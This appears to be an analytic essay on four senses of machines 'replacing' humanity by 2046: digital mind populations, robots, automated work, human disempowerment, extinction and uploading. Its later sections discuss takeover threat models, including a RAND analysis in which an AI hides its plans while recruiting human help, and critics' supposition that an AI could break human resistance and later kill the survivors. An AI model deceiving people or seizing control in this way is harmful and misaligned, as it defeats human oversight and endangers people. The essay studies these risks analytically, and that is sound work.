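New people take decades to replace old ones, whereas machines don't have to be born or grow up. But people who predict that machines will replace humanity may mean any of four things:

- Machines outnumber people.
- Machines do the work that people do now.
- Machines hold the power, so that people no longer decide what happens to them.
- People cease to exist, and only machines are left.

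Replacement by machines requires the human population to fall only if it means that people disappear. A world of ten billion people could also contain a trillion digital minds, employ no human workers and leave every important decision to software. Births and deaths therefore do not limit how soon machines could outnumber people, do their work or hold power over them.

### How fast software can multiply

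A connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte AI system in 80 seconds, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that population changes that would take humans several centuries could therefore happen among digital minds within a fraction of a human lifetime.

As long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to build more hardware and run more copies. Shulman and Bostrom think the number of copies could grow exponentially until something else, such as natural resources, ran short. Wages might then fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be too little for a human to live on.

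In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that an economy of copied minds, or "ems", might double every few weeks. Each em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Today's factories can quickly make more machines but not more workers, whereas in Hanson's economy they can make both. He bases the growth estimate on how long factories take to produce their own mass in equipment, and on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming.

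Two past transitions are weak evidence about a third. A critic on the economics website Econlib (2016) called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. But digital minds could multiply much more slowly than that and still outnumber people by 2046. Starting from a million, thirteen doublings would be enough to match today's human population, or nearly so:

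1 million × 2^13 = 8.2 billion

Thirteen doublings take about a year if the number doubles every four weeks, and thirteen years if it doubles once a year. At the record growth rate of Kenya's population, they would take more than 220 years.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average. If each digital mind used a kilowatt, roughly what one advanced AI chip draws, 8.3 billion of them would need 8.3 terawatts, more than twice the present supply. If each used 20 watts, like a human brain, they would need less than 5% of the present supply. So the maximum number depends heavily on how efficient chips become and how many power stations people build.

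In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller estimates demand by going through the possible uses of digital minds, and supply by projecting the production of AI chips. Most digital minds would be virtual friends, secretaries, game characters and the like, and a small share would be robots. Shiller expects their number to depend more on demand for human-like AI systems than on the supply of chips. The estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so digital minds might outnumber people by 2046 or still be rare.

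### Whether copies count as individuals

These numbers depend on what counts as one mind. Shiller looks for five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system can have all of them without being conscious. Each trait gets a score from 1 to 3, and the total, n, determines how much the system counts:

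weight = n² ÷ 225

A system with the maximum score of 15 counts as one full digital mind. Shiller squares the total score because the traits strengthen each other, so a system that scores 7 counts as 49 ÷ 225, or about 0.22, of a full mind. A billion such systems would count as about 220 million full minds. A different formula would be just as defensible and could give a very different population.

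It is also unclear where one system ends and another begins. A single model on one cluster of chips might talk to its users as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred, because each has a separate relationship with a user. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on a computer network. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so copies with a single shared aim might count as one agent rather than seventeen. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats every running copy as a separate subject, but allows that copies sharing information might form a larger whole. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

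Short lives also make ems harder to count. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies, deleted after a brief task. If each copy runs for an hour, a computer that runs one at a time will host 8,760 in a year, and a forecaster could honestly report either that total or a population of one at any moment.

The choice would matter greatly if digital minds had rights. If every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copied themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. They also warn that money for a universal basic income would soon run out if rapidly multiplying digital minds could claim it.

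*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, avoided counting individual digital minds by asking about their total capacity for welfare. According to Shiller, it asked how long digital minds would take to match the capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. This approach requires some way of comparing a machine's welfare with a person's. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the scale of any AI suffering would still depend on how many subjects a single system contains.

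### Robots

Robots are easier to count, and there are far fewer of them than people. The International Federation of Robotics, IFR (2026), put the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9% from the year before, or one for every 1,660 people. If that growth rate continues, the number will reach about 30 million by 2046. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms in factories. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, many of them for moving goods.

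Human-shaped robots, or humanoids, are rarer still. One estimate for 2025, about 16,000 shipped worldwide, comes from a vendor's blog, Robozaps. Banks expect very fast growth:

| Humanoid robots | Number |
|---|---|
| Shipped worldwide in 2026, forecast by Bank of America | 90,000 |
| Shipped worldwide in 2030, forecast by Bank of America | 1.2 million |
| In use in 2050, forecast by Morgan Stanley | over 1 billion |
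| In use in 2060, forecast by Bank of America | 3 billion |

Fortune (2026) reports the Bank of America figures. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts that adoption will be slow until the mid-2030s and that about 90% of the robots in 2050 will do simple, repetitive work in industry and commerce.

Most of the organizations that publish these numbers have something to gain from optimism. The IFR represents the robot industry, and investment banks can earn fees when robot companies raise money. STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for humanoids, calls the direction of the market beyond dispute in *Humanoid robots*. It also cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production by 2028. In January 2026, Bank of America had already counted more than 50 companies building them.

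Warnings deserve more weight when they come from people who would gain from high sales. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, has said that its rollout will be "agonizingly slow". CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has warned investors about excess capacity.

The forecasts have also sometimes been too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). An article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) gives the bank's forecast for 2030 as 446,000. The bank more than tripled its forecast for the current year, so its forecast for 2050 is unlikely to be reliable.

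For humanoid robots to match the 9.4 billion people expected in the mid-2040s, production would have to grow much faster than even Morgan Stanley expects. If factories made 1.2 million in 2030 and no robots wore out, output would have to rise by about 65% every year until 2046. It would then reach 3.6 billion robots a year, more than thirty times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes annually. Such growth is very unlikely unless robots build most of the factories.

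### Machines do the work

Machines could do most of the world's work without outnumbering people. A robot that runs for 160 hours a week works as many hours as four full-time employees. A billion robots could work about as many hours as the whole human workforce, if they could do the same jobs. Software needs no body for office work, so it could spread faster still.

There is good evidence about what happens when workers become scarce and machines make up for the shortage. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises a study of birth rates and growth between 1950 and 2020 by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. Countries whose birth rate in 1950 was one percentage point lower, for instance three births per 100 people instead of four, had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020. Total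 output showed no significant difference, so fewer workers appear to have produced about as much.

The same pattern appeared within the United States. Among 722 local labour markets, those with a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1940 had about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for changes in who was working.

The economists think firms responded to the shortage by inventing and buying labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates had a larger share of patents in fields such as automation, and productivity grew faster there. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) describes a further test using deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths, mostly of young men, were associated with higher output per person later, while civilian deaths were associated with lower output. This suggests that a shortage of young workers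 matters more than a smaller population. The researchers found no sign that the gains came from more women taking jobs or more spending on each child's education.

This is reassuring about falling birth rates, but less so about AI. In the past, machines filled in for missing workers and wages rose, whereas AI could replace workers who are still there, which might push wages down. According to MIT's summary, future population changes will also be larger and faster. China's working-age population, for example, could fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

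Replacement by machines can also be faster. A fall in births in 2026 doesn't reduce the number of 20-year-old workers until 2046, but a company can replace its staff with software within months.

### Machines hold the power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the world even if no AI system tried to seize it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

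1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in each of these roles. Companies and governments that refuse to use it lose out to those that do.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Voting and spending also lose their force, as people earn less and understand less of what governments do.
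4. Using one institution to control another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people depend on the government, but the government doesn't depend on them.

Oil states provide some evidence for the third step. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can be less responsive to their citizens. Even dictators, however, have needed human police and soldiers, who could refuse orders, and AI could remove that check as well.

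Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment can happen without a fall in population. The world could have 9.4 billion people in 2046, as the UN projects, and almost none of them might be able to influence how it is run.

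Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this story treats technology as the driving force and leaves out resistance. The story includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People might organise, governments might change course, and fear of AI could cause upheaval before the technology could replace anyone, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

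Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect anyone who slows down to lose out to competitors, and AI surveillance to make protests less effective. Still, Jedlička is right that people have often resisted new technologies, and this makes a smooth loss of human power less likely. It could still happen, especially if rival countries fear falling behind.

Another objection is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders could collect the profits and replace managers who worked against them, so power might end up with a small number of rich people instead of with AI. The usual reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that people who lose their savings can't recover by working if nobody needs their labour. For most people, power held by a few rich owners and power held by AI might be hard to tell apart.

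Machines could also gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats whether AI gains power and whether people lose it as separate questions. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money is an example. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and people kept a tenth of it, they would be ten times richer, but they would probably lose any dispute with whoever controlled the other nine-tenths.

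### People cease to exist

Machines can outnumber people without removing them. In a reply to a critic quoted on Econlib, Hanson wrote that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". This offers limited reassurance, because he expects the era to last only a year or two.

If people died out peacefully because they stopped having children, it would take at least most of a lifetime. Even with no further births, nearly seven billion people would still be alive in 2046.

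Absolute disempowerment could be faster, because it would act through deaths. But even with no births, emptying the world in twenty years would require an average of 415 million deaths a year, more than six times the present number. Deaths on that scale could not reasonably be called peaceful, even if hunger rather than violence caused them.

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Vermeer argues that human extinction would be very hard to cause, even deliberately. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team couldn't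 rule out that someone might build such a system, perhaps by accident.

People who take the risk more seriously reply that an AI system wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. Conquerors usually win by breaking resistance, and an AI that had already won could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. They also object that the team examined only three kinds of threat, whereas a system much more intelligent than people might think of others.

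Both replies are reasonable, though the first applies more to eventual extinction than to extinction by 2046. Vermeer's fourth condition also depends on robots. Manufacturers still ship only tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and machines could not yet run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, though they may be able to in the 2040s.

### Mass uploading

Uploading is the one peaceful way in which people could leave the biological population quickly. It means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The balancing equation for the world would then need another term:

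population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths − destructive uploads

People could upload at any age, so the limit on how fast childlessness can shrink a population would not apply. In principle, everyone could leave the biological population in a single year. If scanning left people unharmed, uploading would add digital minds without removing any humans, unless people then chose to end their biological lives.

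For uploading to empty the world by 2046, scientists would first have to map a human brain. They published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly with about 140,000 in 2024, so the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and at that pace the 19 further doublings needed would take until around 2107. Hanson similarly guessed in 2016 that cheap ems would arrive "within perhaps a century".

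A trend based on two data points is unreliable, and AI could greatly speed up the work. To map a human brain by 2040, the size of the largest mapped brain would have to double every ten months, about five times as fast as before. Scientists would also have to learn how each neuron behaves, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Engineers would have to build enough computers to run billions of emulations.

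If uploading became available in 2041, clinics would have to scan about 5 million people a day to scan everyone within five years. Health workers gave more than 30 million COVID-19 vaccinations a day in mid-2021, so the daily number alone isn't implausible. But an injection takes seconds, and scanning a whole brain would presumably take much longer. If each scan occupied a machine for a week, the world would need about 35 million scanners.

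Nearly everyone would also have to agree to be uploaded, and parents would have to decide for their children. Many people would doubt that the upload was really them. If they were right, mass uploading would kill people on a massive scale, even if they chose it willingly. Even if only 1% refused, about 94 million people would remain, more than live in Germany today, and they could keep having children.
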